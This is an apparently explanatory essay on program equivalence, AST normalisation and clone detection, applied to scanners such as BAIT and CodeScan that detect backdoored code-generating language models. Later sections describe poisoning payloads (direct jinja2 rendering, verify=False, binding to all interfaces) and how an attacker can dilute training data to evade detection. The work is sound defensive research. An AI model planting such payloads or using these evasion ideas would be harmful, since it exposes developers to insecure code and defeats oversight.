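For some relations, all four problems are easy. Two lists without repeats contain the same items exactly when sorting them gives the same result, and the sorted list is a first canonical form. A normaliser can sort the names in an import statement this way. For other relations, only some of the problems have known efficient solutions. Two graphs are cospectral if their adjacency matrices have the same eigenvalues. The characteristic polynomial of the matrix is an efficient complete invariant for this relation, but nobody knows an efficient way to convert a graph to one standard graph with the same polynomial.

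If efficiency doesn't matter, a solution to any of the four problems gives a solution to the others, because a program with an equivalence test can search the list for the first item equivalent to *x*. But the list grows exponentially with the length of *x*, so this search is far too slow. The question "is anything at or before this point in the list equivalent to *x*?" is in NP, because the equivalent item is a certificate. If P = NP, a computer could answer that question quickly and find the first such item by binary search. A proof that some relation has an efficient test but no efficient canonical form would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which nobody has done.

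Fortnow and Grochow instead give evidence that the problems differ. They show, for example, that if every efficient complete invariant came with an efficient canonical form, computers could quickly factor large numbers. For an odd number *N* with at least two different prime factors, we can call *x* and *y* equivalent if *x*² and *y*² leave the same remainder when divided by *N*. That remainder is an efficient complete invariant. For *N* = 15, the numbers 2, 7, 8 and 13 are equivalent because their squares all leave remainder 4.

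An efficient canonical form that maps all four numbers to 2 would let us factor 15. We pick one of the four at random and subtract its canonical form, 2. Picking 7 gives 5, whose greatest common divisor with 15 is 5, a factor of 15. Picking 8 gives 6, whose greatest common divisor with 15 is 3, the other factor. Picking 2 or 13 gives neither factor, so each attempt works half the time. The same method would work at least half the time for any such *N*, including numbers with hundreds of digits that nobody can currently factor.

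Similar evidence suggests that a test can't always be turned efficiently into a complete invariant. If it always could, quantum computers could efficiently solve every problem in NP whose "yes" answers each have exactly one certificate, which would be surprising.

A scanner with a fast and reliable equivalence test could work without an answer to the open question, because it has few completions to compare. Yan and colleagues use 20 prompts for each kind of flaw, so a candidate token gives 20 completions, or 190 pairs, and the scanner could compare them all. A canonical form would save time and let the scanner look up a completion in a large list of known payloads without comparing it with each one.

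### Languages that do have canonical forms

Some restricted languages have canonical forms that a computer can find. One example is basic regular expressions, which are patterns that programmers use to check text such as usernames. In these patterns, `*` means "repeated any number of times, including none", so `a(ba)*` and `(ab)*a` match the same strings: `a`, `aba`, `ababa` and so on.

To find a canonical form, consider what may still follow after each possible beginning. At the start, the rest of the string must match `a(ba)*`. After `a`, it must match `(ba)*`, which includes the empty string, so the text may also stop there. After `ab`, it must match `a(ba)*` again, just as at the start. After any wrong letter, nothing that follows can produce a match. These three situations are the states of a small machine:

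| State | What may follow | After reading `a` | After reading `b` | Match if the text ends here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | `a(ba)*` | go to 2 | go to 3 | no |
| 2 | `(ba)*` | go to 3 | go to 1 | yes |
| 3 | nothing | stay in 3 | stay in 3 | no |

This is the minimal automaton, the smallest machine of its kind that matches the right strings. Its states depend only on which strings match, so starting from `(ab)*a` produces the same table. If a program numbers the states in the order it first reaches them, two basic regular expressions are equivalent exactly when their tables are identical.

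The table can be much larger than the pattern. To check whether the 20th letter from the end is an `a`, the machine has to record which of the last 20 letters were `a`, which takes 2²⁰ states, or about a million. Python's regular expressions also support backreferences, which can require a later part of the text to repeat an earlier part. Patterns with backreferences can describe sets of strings that no such automaton can recognise.

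Integer expressions that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication also have a canonical form, which you get by multiplying them out. For example, `(n + 1) * (n + 1)` becomes `n * n + 2 * n + 1`. Two such expressions are equivalent exactly when their expanded forms have the same coefficients. The expanded form can also be exponentially longer than the original.

The Flask completions don't belong to any of these languages, because they read files and call libraries. A designer can still treat each library call as a black box. Two snippets that make the same calls with the same arguments in the same order, and combine the results in the same way, are equivalent whatever the calls do. This method is sound, but it can't merge programs whose equivalence depends on what the library does. For example, it can't merge `jinja2.Template(text)` with `jinja2.Template(text, autoescape=False)`,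 which behave alike only because escaping is off by default.

### Is insecurity extensional?

The other objection is that Rice's theorem covers only extensional properties, and a security flaw might not be one, depending on how we define it. In the Flask example, we could define the flaw as "the code calls `jinja2.Template` directly". If this means that the call appears in the text, a parser can decide it. We could also define the flaw as "a visitor can make the page run a script of their choice". If we treat the function as a map from a visitor's name to a page, this property depends only on which pages the function returns, so it is extensional. Some functions have it and others don't, so by Rice's theorem it is undecidable.

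The two rules often disagree. Suppose that `text` and `hello.html` both contain `<h1>Hello {{ name }}</h1>`, where Jinja2 replaces `{{ name }}` with the visitor's name:

| Completion | Calls `jinja2.Template`? | Can run a visitor's script? |
|---|---|---|
| `return render_template("hello.html", name=name)` | no | no |
| `return jinja2.Template(text).render(name=name)` | yes | yes |
| `return jinja2.Template(text, autoescape=True).render(name=name)` | yes | no |
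| `return "<h1>Hello " + name + "</h1>"` | no | yes |

The textual rule raises a false alarm on the completion that turns escaping on, and misses the flaw in the one that doesn't use Jinja2. Yan and colleagues name their first class of flaw "Cross-site scripting via direct use of jinja2", which combines a behaviour with a way of writing it. That suits their purpose, since a poisoned model has learned one way of writing the flaw. But a developer who wants to know whether a web page is safe needs the behavioural definition.

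Their other two classes show that the choice of inputs and outputs also matters. One is disabled certificate validation, as in `requests.get(url, verify=False)`, which fetches a web page without checking the server's identity. The program returns the same page as a secure one when the server is genuine, and behaves differently only when an impostor answers. The flaw is therefore extensional only if the program's input includes everything that other machines might send.

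The remaining class is binding to all network interfaces, which lets other machines connect to a program that may have been meant only for its own computer. Such a program could return the same values as a safe one. If we count only return values as output, the flaw is not extensional and the classical theorem doesn't apply. The theorem does apply if we also count the program's requests to the operating system, because the flaw is then extensional.

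### Different programs with the same flaw

Two programs can share a flaw without being semantically equivalent. A completion that renders `order.html` directly with Jinja2 returns a different page from one that renders `unsubscribe.html`, but if both pages include the visitor's name, both completions have the same flaw. Semantic equivalence is therefore a finer relation than a scanner needs.

A more suitable standard allows a normaliser to merge any programs, as long as it never merges one that has the flaw with one that lacks it. By this standard, replacing `"order.html"` with `VAL` is usually harmless, even though it merges programs that aren't equivalent, but replacing `True` with `VAL` in `autoescape=True` is still a mistake. Yan and colleagues report a similar problem with certificate checks, where completions that lack the insecure `verify` argument can end up in the same group as those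 that have it.

For a behavioural flaw, insecure programs still have infinitely many normal forms under the looser standard, by the same argument as for programs that compute a given function. However, the looser standard lets a designer add useful rules that do not preserve equivalence, such as ignoring file names.

### Rice's theorem for the way a program runs

Programmers often care about properties that depend on how a program runs as well as on what it returns. Take the question of whether a program ever calls `jinja2.Template` while it runs. Let `p` be a program that only does arithmetic:

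```python
def greet(name):
    p(x)            # arithmetic only
    return jinja2.Template(text).render(name=name)
```

A parser can easily find the call in the text. But `greet` makes the call only if `p` halts on `x`, so deciding whether `greet` ever makes it would solve the halting problem. Whether the call happens is therefore undecidable, even though it isn't a question about the program's output.

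Several researchers have extended Rice's theorem to families of such properties, which they call intensional. According to Baldan and colleagues, Andrea Asperti began in 2008 with properties that depend on both the function a program computes and its asymptotic complexity, meaning how its running time or memory use grows with the size of the input. One example is "sorts a list in time proportional to *n* log *n*". Merge sort has this property, but insertion sort doesn't, because it computes the same function in time proportional to *n*² in the worst case. Asperti showed that non-trivial properties of this kind are also undecidable.

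Moyen and Simonsen found a more general condition. Take any two programs `a` and `b`, and build a third from an arbitrary program `x`:

```python
def switch(n):
    v = x(0)
    if v == 0:
        return a(n)
    if v == 1:
        return b(n)
    while True:
        pass
```

If `x(0)` returns 0, `switch` behaves like `a`, and if it returns 1, `switch` behaves like `b`. Suppose a checker accepted every program of the same kind as `a` and rejected every program of the same kind as `b`. Running it on `switch` would then tell us whether `x(0)` returns 0 or 1, with any answer allowed if it does neither. No algorithm can do even that for every `x`, and for the same reason no scanner can flag every version of the insecure Flask completion without also flagging some version of the secure one.

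The argument works for every notion of "the same kind" that the wrapping preserves. On a suitable model of computation, the wrapping preserves asymptotic running time, because running `x(0)` adds the same amount of time whatever `n` is. So a checker can't accept every program that runs in time proportional to *n* log *n* and reject every program that takes time proportional to *n*².

Baldan and colleagues reach a similar theorem by generalising Kleene's result about programs with access to their own source code. Their theorem applies to properties that are preserved both by fixing some of a program's inputs in advance and by running the program through a suitable interpreter. It also limits checkers that are allowed to be cautious. For example, a checker that never wrongly confirms that a program takes at least cubic time must fail to confirm at least one program in every complexity class,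 including some that take exponential time.

Baldan and colleagues also give the number of different variables a program uses during a run as an example of a property that doesn't meet their conditions. A run that never ends still uses a definite number of variables, which is enough to break the rule about fixing inputs. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover this property, though that alone doesn't make it decidable.

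The wrapping argument also fails for properties of a program's text. If `a` contains `verify=False` and `b` doesn't, a `switch` that includes the text of `a` contains `verify=False` whatever `x` does. A scanner can decide exactly whether a snippet contains `verify=False`. But the payload in Yan and colleagues' tests can also be `requests.get(url, verify=flag_enc)`, which hides the value behind a variable, and a rule that looks for the literal text would miss it.

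## Which differences between programs does AST normalisation remove, and which does it leave?

AST normalisation removes differences in layout, names and constants, and extra rules can remove some differences in how a programmer writes a calculation or a loop. Programs that do the same job with a different arrangement of statements stay apart unless someone has written a rule for that arrangement. Most normalisers work in steps. The table lists the common ones, roughly from weakest to strongest:

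| Step | A pair it merges | Sound in Python? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop comments and layout | `x = 1  # start` and `x=1` | yes, with rare exceptions |
| Rename variables | `n = 5; print(n)` and `k = 5; print(k)` | only with numbered names, for variables the snippet creates |
| Replace constants and arguments with placeholders | `open("a.txt")` and `open("b.txt")` | no |
| Sort operands | `a + b` and `b + a` | for numbers, but not for strings |
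| Fold constants | `60 * 60` and `3600` | yes, if the normaliser follows Python's arithmetic |
| Rewrite one construct into another | `i += 1` and `i = i + 1` | depends on the rule |

### Comments, layout and names

Parsing drops comments, redundant brackets and spacing, but the tree keeps the block structure that indentation determines in Python. Dropping these details doesn't change a program's behaviour unless the program reads its own source. Removing docstrings, the descriptive strings at the top of a file or function, can change behaviour because a running program can read them, and some command-line tools print them as help text.

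The simplest way to remove variable names is to replace them all with `VAR`. This is unsound because it loses track of which variables are the same:

```
f(a, b)  →  f(VAR, VAR)
f(a, a)  →  f(VAR, VAR)
```

Replacing every variable name with the same placeholder turns both `max(a, b)` and `max(a, a)` into `max(VAR, VAR)`, although the first returns the larger of two numbers and the second always returns `a`. Numbering the placeholders in order of first appearance keeps them distinct, as `max(VAR1, VAR2)` and `max(VAR1, VAR1)`. *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research* (Roy and Cordy, 2007) makes the same distinction between "renamed" copies, whose names may differ in any way, and "parameterised" copies, whose names differ consistently.

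The numbering has to continue through the whole snippet. *TipsC* (Sharma, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that compares students' C programs and restarts the numbering in each expression. The tool distinguishes `f(a, b)` from `f(a, a)`, but it gives `f(a); g(a)` and `f(a); g(b)` the same form.

Even consistent numbering is sound only for variables that the snippet creates, and a model's completion also uses variables from the prompt. If the prompt defines `price` and `discount`, then `return price - discount` and `return discount - price` both become `return VAR1 - VAR2`. A normaliser can avoid this by keeping the prompt's names, but then completions for different prompts do not match whenever the prompts use different names for the same thing. The false merge may therefore be worth accepting in a scanner that compares completions across prompts.

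Normalisation needs to keep the names of library functions, since the choice between `render_template` and `jinja2.Template` can determine whether the output is secure. Shirafuji and Watanobe (2023), in *Deduplicating and Ranking Solution Programs for Suggesting Reference Solutions*, use the syntax tree to identify names that the programmer defined, and number only those. They tested their normaliser on 150,483 correct Python solutions to 44 beginners' exercises. For an average exercise, removing exact copies left 70% of the programs, and 40% were still distinct after the normaliser had also dropped comments, docstrings and layout and numbered the names. The latter figure was below 1% for the first exercise and 85% for one of the harder ones. All the solutions to an exercise had passed the same tests, so many of the remaining differences are probably false splits between programs that behave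 the same.

### Constants and arguments

Replacing every constant with `VAL` makes `verify=True` and `verify=False` identical, as it does the two settings of `autoescape`. Typed placeholders, such as `STRING` or `BOOLEAN`, don't help here because both values are Booleans.

A stronger version replaces each whole argument with `ARG`. This merges `verify=False` with `verify=flag_enc`, the variant of Yan and colleagues' test payload that keeps the value in a variable. But it also merges both with `verify=True`, and it merges `render(name=name)` with `render(name=escape(name))`, which makes the visitor's name harmless before putting it on the page. Yan and colleagues use `ARG` as well as `VAR` and `VAL` in CodeScan, so its grouping step is unsound.

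### Operands and calculations

Sorting operands alphabetically gives `a + b` and `b + a` the same form. In Python, `+` also joins strings, where order matters. For example, `"un" + "do"` is `"undo"`, but `"do" + "un"` is `"doun"`. A syntax tree records the `+` but not the types of `a` and `b`, so a normaliser that sorts the operands of every `+` is unsound because it can merge expressions that produce different results.

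A careful rule could sort operands only when one is a numeric literal, as in `x + 1`. This is sound for Python's built-in types, because `x + 1` and `1 + x` either give the same result or both fail. But the rule still treats `a + b` and `b + a` as different, even when both variables always hold numbers.

Even when both operands are numbers, swapping them can change the result if computing them has side effects. Suppose `next(it)` returns 1 the first time and 2 the second. Then `10 * next(it) + next(it)` is 12, while `next(it) + 10 * next(it)` is 21. The operands of `and` can't always be swapped either. The condition `n != 0 and 10 / n > 1` is false when `n` is 0, but swapping its operands makes the program stop with a division error.

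Constant folding replaces a calculation on constants with its result, so `60 * 60` becomes `3600`. The normaliser has to leave `1 / 0` unfolded, because the program raises an error when it reaches that expression. It also has to keep the order of floating-point additions, because in Python `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001 but `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6.

Constant folding can turn a condition into `False`, and a normaliser can then delete the code under it. This is usually sound, but a Python function that contains `yield` anywhere, even in code that never runs, returns a generator instead of an ordinary value. Deleting the function's only `yield` therefore changes what it returns.

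The order of the steps matters too. If constant folding comes before placeholder substitution, `60 * 60` and `3600` both become `VAL`. If substitution comes first, `60 * 60` becomes `VAL * VAL`, which can no longer be folded to match the `VAL` from `3600`.

### Loops and other constructs

Even very simple tasks have several common solutions. One of the exercises in Shirafuji and Watanobe's data is to print "Hello World" 1,000 times. Its 5,191 solutions had 234 distinct forms after normalisation, and the five most common covered 80% of the solutions:

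| Form | Share of solutions |
|---|---|
| `for i in range(1000)` | 51% |
| `while i < 1000`, with `i = i + 1` | 10% |
| `for _ in range(1000)` | 8% |
| `while i < 1000`, with `i += 1` | 7% |
| `for i in range(0, 1000)` | 4% |

A few rewrite rules would merge all five. Removing the 0 from `range(0, 1000)` is sound as long as `range` has its usual meaning. Turning `i += 1` into `i = i + 1` is sound for numbers but not for lists. If `a` and `b` name the same list, `a += [2]` changes the list under both names, whereas `a = a + [2]` creates a new list and leaves `b` unchanged.

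Rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop is sound only under more conditions. The `for` loop above leaves `i` at 999 and the `while` loop leaves it at 1,000, so the rule is sound only if nothing later reads `i`. Sharma and colleagues' tool rewrites both kinds of C loop into a single `LOOP`, moving the `for` loop's update step to the end of the body. If the body contains `continue`, which skips to the next repetition, the original `for` loop still runs its update step, but the rewritten loop skips it and may never end.

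Sharma and colleagues call their `LOOP` an approximation. A few false merges do little harm in their tool, which finds similar programs to give students hints and tolerates small differences that remain after normalisation. Marks varied 47% less within the tool's groups than across all submissions to an exercise. Even so, 100 submissions typically fell into 30 to 40 groups, of which 20 to 30 contained a single program.

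### Six snippets and fifteen pairs

The effect of each step is easier to see on a small set of programs. Each of these six snippets is the body of a function with one parameter, `p`, which holds a web address in the first three and a file name in the others:

```python
# A
r = requests.get(p, verify=True)
return r.text

# B
r = requests.get(p, verify=False)
return r.text

# C
page = requests.get(p, verify=True)
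return page.text

# D
with open(p) as f:
    return f.read()

# E
f = open(p)
return f.read()

# F
with open(p) as file:
    return file.read()
```

Two snippets are equivalent here if they always return the same text or both fail. By this definition, A and C are equivalent, and so are D, E and F. B is not equivalent to A or C, because it accepts a page from an impostor and they don't. D and F close the file right after reading it, while E leaves that to Python's automatic clean-up. This difference could matter in a program that opens thousands of files, but it doesn't affect the text that a single call returns.

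Six snippets make 15 pairs, of which four are equivalent: AC, DE, DF and EF. The next table adds one step at a time and lists the pairs that each normaliser merges correctly, merges falsely or splits falsely. Each normaliser correctly keeps apart the pairs not listed for it.

| Steps so far | Correct merges | False merges | False splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop comments and layout | none | none | AC, DE, DF, EF |
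| Number the variables the snippet creates | AC, DF | none | DE, EF |
| Replace constants with `VAL` | AC, DF | AB, BC | DE, EF |
| Rewrite `f = open(p)` as `with open(p) as f` | AC, DE, DF, EF | AB, BC | none |

On these snippets, replacing constants with a placeholder puts the one insecure snippet in the same group as two secure ones and adds no correct merges. If the normaliser kept `True` and `False` and replaced only strings and numbers, it would get all 15 pairs right.

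That success wouldn't carry over to servers that insecurely bind to all network interfaces. An insecure server binds to the address `"0.0.0.0"`, while one that accepts connections only from its own computer binds to `"127.0.0.1"`. The difference is in a string, so replacing strings makes the insecure server indistinguishable from the secure one. The constants a normaliser can safely replace therefore depend on the flaw.

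### Clone types

Programmers were comparing syntax trees long before anyone scanned models. They were looking for clones, pieces of code that someone has copied or written twice, because a bug in one copy probably needs fixing in the others. Researchers usually sort clones into four types, which Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, define as follows:

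- **Type 1:** the fragments differ only in comments, spacing and layout.
- **Type 2:** they may also differ in names, types and constants.
- **Type 3:** they may also have added, removed or changed statements.
- **Type 4:** they do the same job but have different syntax.

Removing comments and layout merges Type 1 clones, and replacing names, types and constants with placeholders merges Type 2 clones. But Types 1 to 3 describe how similar two fragments look, so Type 2 clones, such as snippets A and B above, need not behave alike. A normaliser that merges every Type 2 pair is therefore unsound by definition.

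Type 4 is the only clone type defined by what the code does, but its definition is looser than semantic equivalence. Roy and Cordy's example pairs a loop that computes a factorial with a recursive function that does the same. Given a negative number, the loop ends at once with the answer 1, but the function keeps calling itself until the program crashes.

The boundaries between the types are also vague. *MAGNET* (2025) describes the boundary between Types 3 and 4 as "often ambiguous". Roy and Cordy put fragments with reordered statements in either type, depending on whether one looks at the text or the behaviour. They also cite an experiment in which three experts disagreed about more than 60% of the clones a tool had found.

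A normaliser needs a specific rule for each kind of Type 3 or Type 4 difference, and some of these rules are hard to write. *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (2026) examined Type 4 clones in Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. The most common difference, found in 22% of cases, was in calls to the program's other functions, often because one version had split its work into smaller functions. A normaliser can sometimes undo this by replacing each call with the body of the called function. In another 16% of cases, the two functions used different algorithms, and no general rule turns one algorithm into another.

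Many newer clone detectors learn to recognise Type 4 clones from examples instead of applying rules. Xu and colleagues tested such detectors on 51 kinds of small rewrite that preserve behaviour, such as renaming a variable or changing the form of a loop. They measured F1, which combines the share of reported clones that are real with the share of real clones reported. Of 25 combinations of detector and dataset that scored above 90% before the rewrites, 21 lost at least 10 percentage points when the researchers combined the rewrites. The rewrites did not include new algorithms, so these detectors were still sensitive to differences that suitable normalising rules can remove.

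### Comparing trees by similarity

Ira Baxter and colleagues described one of the first clone detectors to use syntax trees in *Clone Detection Using Abstract Syntax Trees* (1998). A large program has too many subtrees to compare every pair, so their method first computes a short code, called a hash, for each subtree and compares only subtrees with the same hash. To find clones that aren't exact, the hash leaves out small parts of the tree such as variable names. At this stage the method works like a normaliser with a single placeholder. It then compares the full subtrees in each group and computes

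similarity = 2*S* / (2*S* + *L* + *R*),

where *S* is the number of nodes that the two trees share, and *L* and *R* are the numbers of nodes found only in the first or only in the second. It reports a pair as a clone if the similarity is above a chosen threshold. According to Roy and Cordy, Baxter and colleagues found that clones made up 12.7% of one software system.

Two programs can have a high similarity score even when an extra statement in one gives them different normal forms. But the score doesn't distinguish small differences that matter a lot from harmless ones. If we count `requests.get(p, verify=True)` as six nodes, it shares five with the version that has `verify=False`, so the similarity is 10/12, or 0.83. Changing the harmless argument `p` to `q` gives the same score.

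Similarity also doesn't divide programs into separate groups. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and the second of three six-node trees differs from each of the others in one node. The second is then a clone of both. But if the first and third share only four nodes, their similarity is 0.67, so they aren't clones of each other. This can't happen with normal forms, because two programs that share a normal form with a third also share it with each other.

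### When do rewrite rules give a unique normal form?

Most normalising steps are rewrite rules, which replace one pattern in a program with another. If a program matches several rules, the result may depend on which one the normaliser applies first. The rules guarantee a single result if they are terminating, meaning that rewriting always stops, and confluent, meaning that any two sequences of rewrites from the same program can be continued until they reach the same program.

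The first is termination, which means that every sequence of rewrites ends. The rule `x + y → y + x` doesn't terminate, since it can swap the same two operands forever. Sorting does terminate, because it swaps operands only when they are in the wrong order.

The second property is confluence. If different rewrites can turn one program into two different programs, further rewriting must be able to bring both to a common form. When rules have both properties, every program has exactly one normal form. Two programs have the same normal form if and only if a chain of rewrites, each used forwards or backwards, connects them.

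Rules can be correct and terminate without being confluent. These three hold for whole numbers:

```
0 + x        →  x
-x + x       →  0
(x + y) + z  →  x + (y + z)
```

Suppose a normaliser rewrites `0 + x` to `x`, `-x + x` to `0`, and `(x + y) + z` to `x + (y + z)`. The second and third rules both apply to `(-a + a) + b`. The second gives `0 + b`, which the first turns into `b`. The third gives `-a + (a + b)`, to which no rule applies. The expression therefore has two normal forms, so the normaliser could give different results for programs that are equivalent under its own rules.

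Adding the rule `-x + (x + y) → y` closes this gap. In 1970 Donald Knuth and Peter Bendix published a procedure that looks for such gaps where two rules overlap and adds a rule wherever the results differ. Checking the overlaps is enough because, as Max Newman proved in 1942, terminating rules are confluent if any two expressions reached from the same expression in one step can be rewritten to a common expression.

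For the three rules above, the procedure stops with a confluent set of ten rules. These still don't merge `a + b` with `b + a`, because none of the original rules changes the order of the operands. For other sets of rules, the procedure may run forever or reach an equation, such as `x + y = y + x`, that it can't turn into a terminating rule.

### The word problem

No procedure can find terminating and confluent rules for every finite list of equations. If one could, comparing normal forms would solve the word problem, the problem of deciding whether two expressions are equal under a given list of equations. In 1947 Emil Post and Andrey Markov independently proved that the word problem is undecidable, even when the expressions are plain strings of symbols.

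Like Moyen and Simonsen's example of an undecidable join, the proof links the successive states of a machine, but it represents each state as a string. Each step changes only a few neighbouring symbols, so a finite list of replacements covers every step, and a few more replacements reduce any halted state to the symbol `H`. A chain of replacements then connects the starting string to `H` exactly when the machine halts. Using the replacements backwards adds no false connections, because each state of a running machine has only one next state.

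This limit is separate from Rice's theorem. Even if a designer gives up on recognising all equivalent programs and instead lists a few dozen changes for the normaliser to ignore, there may, depending on the list, be no computable normaliser that merges exactly the programs those changes connect.

### Completeness for a stated set of transformations

A designer can still ask for a normaliser that ignores every change on the list, even if it also merges other programs. Such a normaliser is complete relative to a set of transformations, meaning that *N*(*t*(*p*)) = *N*(*p*) for every transformation *t* in the set and every program *p*. Any sequence of these transformations then leaves the normal form unchanged. For example, numbering variables by first appearance is complete for consistent renaming, but not for semantic equivalence.

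Two steps that are each complete for one transformation may not be complete for both when a normaliser runs them one after the other. Take `f(a * b, a)`, where `a` and `b` are numbers that the snippet has created, and suppose a normaliser should ignore both the variables' names and the order of the factors:

| Program | Sort, then number | Number, then sort |
|---|---|---|
| `f(a * b, a)` | `f(VAR1 * VAR2, VAR1)` | `f(VAR1 * VAR2, VAR1)` |
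| `f(z * b, z)` (`a` renamed to `z`) | `f(VAR1 * VAR2, VAR2)` | `f(VAR1 * VAR2, VAR1)` |
| `f(b * a, a)` (factors swapped) | `f(VAR1 * VAR2, VAR1)` | `f(VAR1 * VAR2, VAR2)` |

All three programs should normalise to the same form, but whether the normaliser numbers the variables first or sorts the factors first, one program ends up with a different form from the other two. The normaliser could instead try every possible numbering, sort the factors each time, and keep the alphabetically first result. That works, but a program with ten variables requires trying 3,628,800 numberings.

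Relative completeness comes from research on malware, whose writers change their code to avoid detection. Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2007), in *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection*, call a detector complete for a transformation if it flags every program that contains a transformed copy of the malware, and sound if it flags only those programs. They prove that a detector is complete if it compares programs by features that the transformation never changes. Completeness alone doesn't make a detector useful, and the same is true of normalisers.

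The detector for renaming also uses numbered names, but it numbers variables in the order in which a running program first assigns values to them. With some restrictions on the renaming, it is sound and complete.

Dalla Preda and colleagues also analyse an existing detector that compares a program with a template of the malware's behaviour. They find it complete for three of four common transformations: reordering code, inserting instructions that have no effect, and renaming variables. It isn't complete for the fourth, replacing an instruction with an equivalent one, because it matches two instructions only if they have the same main operator. For example, it would not match `x + x` with `2 * x`.

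These results assume that the detector can always correctly determine the order in which a program's instructions can run and whether a stretch of code leaves a given value unchanged. The second problem is undecidable in general, so a working detector that avoids false alarms must sometimes fail to recognise that inserted code has no effect. It will then miss malware that it would catch under the theorem's assumptions.

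## How does a scanner get from normalised code to a verdict on the model?

A scanner tries tokens one at a time as the start of the model's answers, and flags the model if insecure code recurs across unrelated prompts. Normalisation determines which completions count as the same code. CodeScan's normaliser makes both false splits (treating equivalent code as different) and false merges (treating different code as equivalent), so the scanner's other steps have to tolerate the splits and repair the merges. BAIT, an earlier scanner, does not use normalisation.

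### How BAIT finds a payload without the trigger

To check an image classifier for a backdoor, a scanner can take each possible label and search for a trigger that produces it. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call this arguably the most successful approach in a US intelligence programme on backdoor detection. But a language model can write any text, so it has far more possible outputs than a classifier has labels. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token payloads, and the scanner would have to search for a trigger for each one.

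*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this search by looking for the payload and ignoring the trigger. Poisoned examples train a model to start the payload after the trigger, and also to continue a payload that has already begun, because the model predicts each token partly from the earlier tokens in its answer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training examples are poisoned and their answers all begin with the same two tokens, as do 10 of the clean answers. Of the 110 answers with that beginning, 100 continue with the payload. The model could still learn to continue it only when the trigger is present, but only 10 clean examples train it to make that distinction.

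Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound from this idea. Let α be the probability that the model writes the whole payload when the trigger is present, and *m* the payload's length in tokens. If clean training data never contains the payload, then after the first *t* − 1 tokens of the payload, the average probability of the next one is at least about

α^((*t* + 1)/*m*).

For α = 0.8 and *m* = 10, the bound is 0.78 for the last token and higher for earlier tokens. The bound's assumption about clean data fits an unusual sentence better than a line of Python that opens a file.

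An attacker can weaken the effect by adding clean answers that contain pieces of the payload. When Shen and colleagues tried this, they had to alter 40% of the training data before BAIT missed the backdoor. By then the model's score on ordinary prompts had fallen by a third, and it produced the payload for about a tenth of the prompts without a trigger.

For each candidate first token, BAIT takes these steps:

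1. Append the token to 20 clean prompts.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts.
3. Choose a likely token from this average, append it to all 20 prompts, and repeat from step 2 until the sequence ends or has 20 tokens.
4. Compute the average probability of the chosen tokens, which Shen and colleagues call the Q-Score.

BAIT flags the model if any candidate has a Q-Score above 0.9. It drops a candidate early if the probabilities in step 2 are spread over many tokens. If they are concentrated on a few tokens, it also checks what would follow each one. One test model had the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". But the most likely word after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have".

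### Why BAIT makes mistakes on code

BAIT treats a predictable continuation as a sign of poisoning, but harmless code is often predictable too. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) cites Hindle and colleagues' 2012 finding that simple statistical models can predict code even more easily than ordinary text. Language models give a high probability to code that appears often, according to *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025), so a common idiom can get a high Q-Score. In one of Yan and colleagues' tests, BAIT started from the payload's true first token and arrived at standard text that identifies a program as a web browser. This harmless line scored 0.899, above their threshold of 0.85 for code.

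BAIT can also miss a real payload because step 2 averages probabilities across prompts. Suppose a poisoned model continues `with open("` with the right file name for each of the 20 prompts, each time with a probability close to 1. If all 20 names differ, each name's average probability is only about 0.05. This looks the same as if the model were guessing, so BAIT may drop the candidate. If BAIT keeps the candidate, it appends one file name to all 20 prompts, and that name's low probability lowers the Q-Score. Varied code after the payload has a similar effect. In another of Yan and colleagues' tests, BAIT recovered a complete payload that turned off certificate checks, but its Q-Score was only 0.719.

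Normalisation removes differences in file names, but it doesn't help with idioms and may make them more of a problem. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares human code with code from three language models in Python, Java and C. ChatGPT's Python was less predictable than human Python when measured on exact tokens, but once names were normalised, all three models' code was more predictable than human code in every language. A scanner that normalises completions is therefore likely to find plenty of recurring code in clean models, so the separate check for insecure code is essential.

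### From a listed flaw to 20 completions

Yan and colleagues presented CodeScan at CCS, a computer security conference, in November 2026. The user chooses a class of flaw from a list, such as direct use of Jinja2, and runs a separate scan for each class, so this kind of scan can't find a flaw that isn't on the list. Each scan needs 20 prompts that a clean model would complete securely. For the Jinja2 scan, Yan and colleagues took ordinary Flask code and cut it off just before `render_template`, where a poisoned model would write the payload.

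BAIT forces the same continuation on every prompt, whereas CodeScan lets the model complete each prompt separately after the candidate token, so each completion can use the file name that fits its prompt. CodeScan also needs only the text of the completions, so it works on models whose providers don't reveal token probabilities. The candidate tokens don't have to come from the scanned model's vocabulary. Yan and colleagues used vocabularies from other model families to scan three poisoned models and detected all three.

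A full pass over 32,000 tokens takes 640,000 completions. CodeScan can stop much earlier on a poisoned model, as soon as it finds recurring code with the chosen flaw.

### Grouping completions line by line

CodeScan removes comments and blank lines from the completions and splits them into lines. It parses the first line of each completion, substitutes the placeholders `VAR`, `VAL` and `ARG`, and groups the lines that have the same normalised tree. If one tree is common enough, CodeScan repeats the process on the next line of the completions in that group. Otherwise, it stops and saves the lines before that point.

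For the Flask payload, the saved lines might look like this:

```
with open(ARG) as VAR:
    return jinja2.Template(ARG).render(ARG)
```

After the `return`, each completion continues with the next code in its own file. The forms diverge there, which lets CodeScan cut the completions off at the end of the payload without knowing the payload's length in advance.

Whether a form is common enough depends on the sizes of the groups. With the default thresholds, CodeScan applies these rules:

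- If the largest group has more than 5 completions and is at least twice as large as the next, keep only that group.
- Otherwise, compute the entropy of the group sizes. If it is more than 0.85 of its maximum, keep no group.
- If the entropy is within that limit, keep the two largest groups and follow each one separately.

Entropy measures how evenly the completions are spread over the groups. If *pᵢ* is the share of completions in group *i*, the entropy is

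*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

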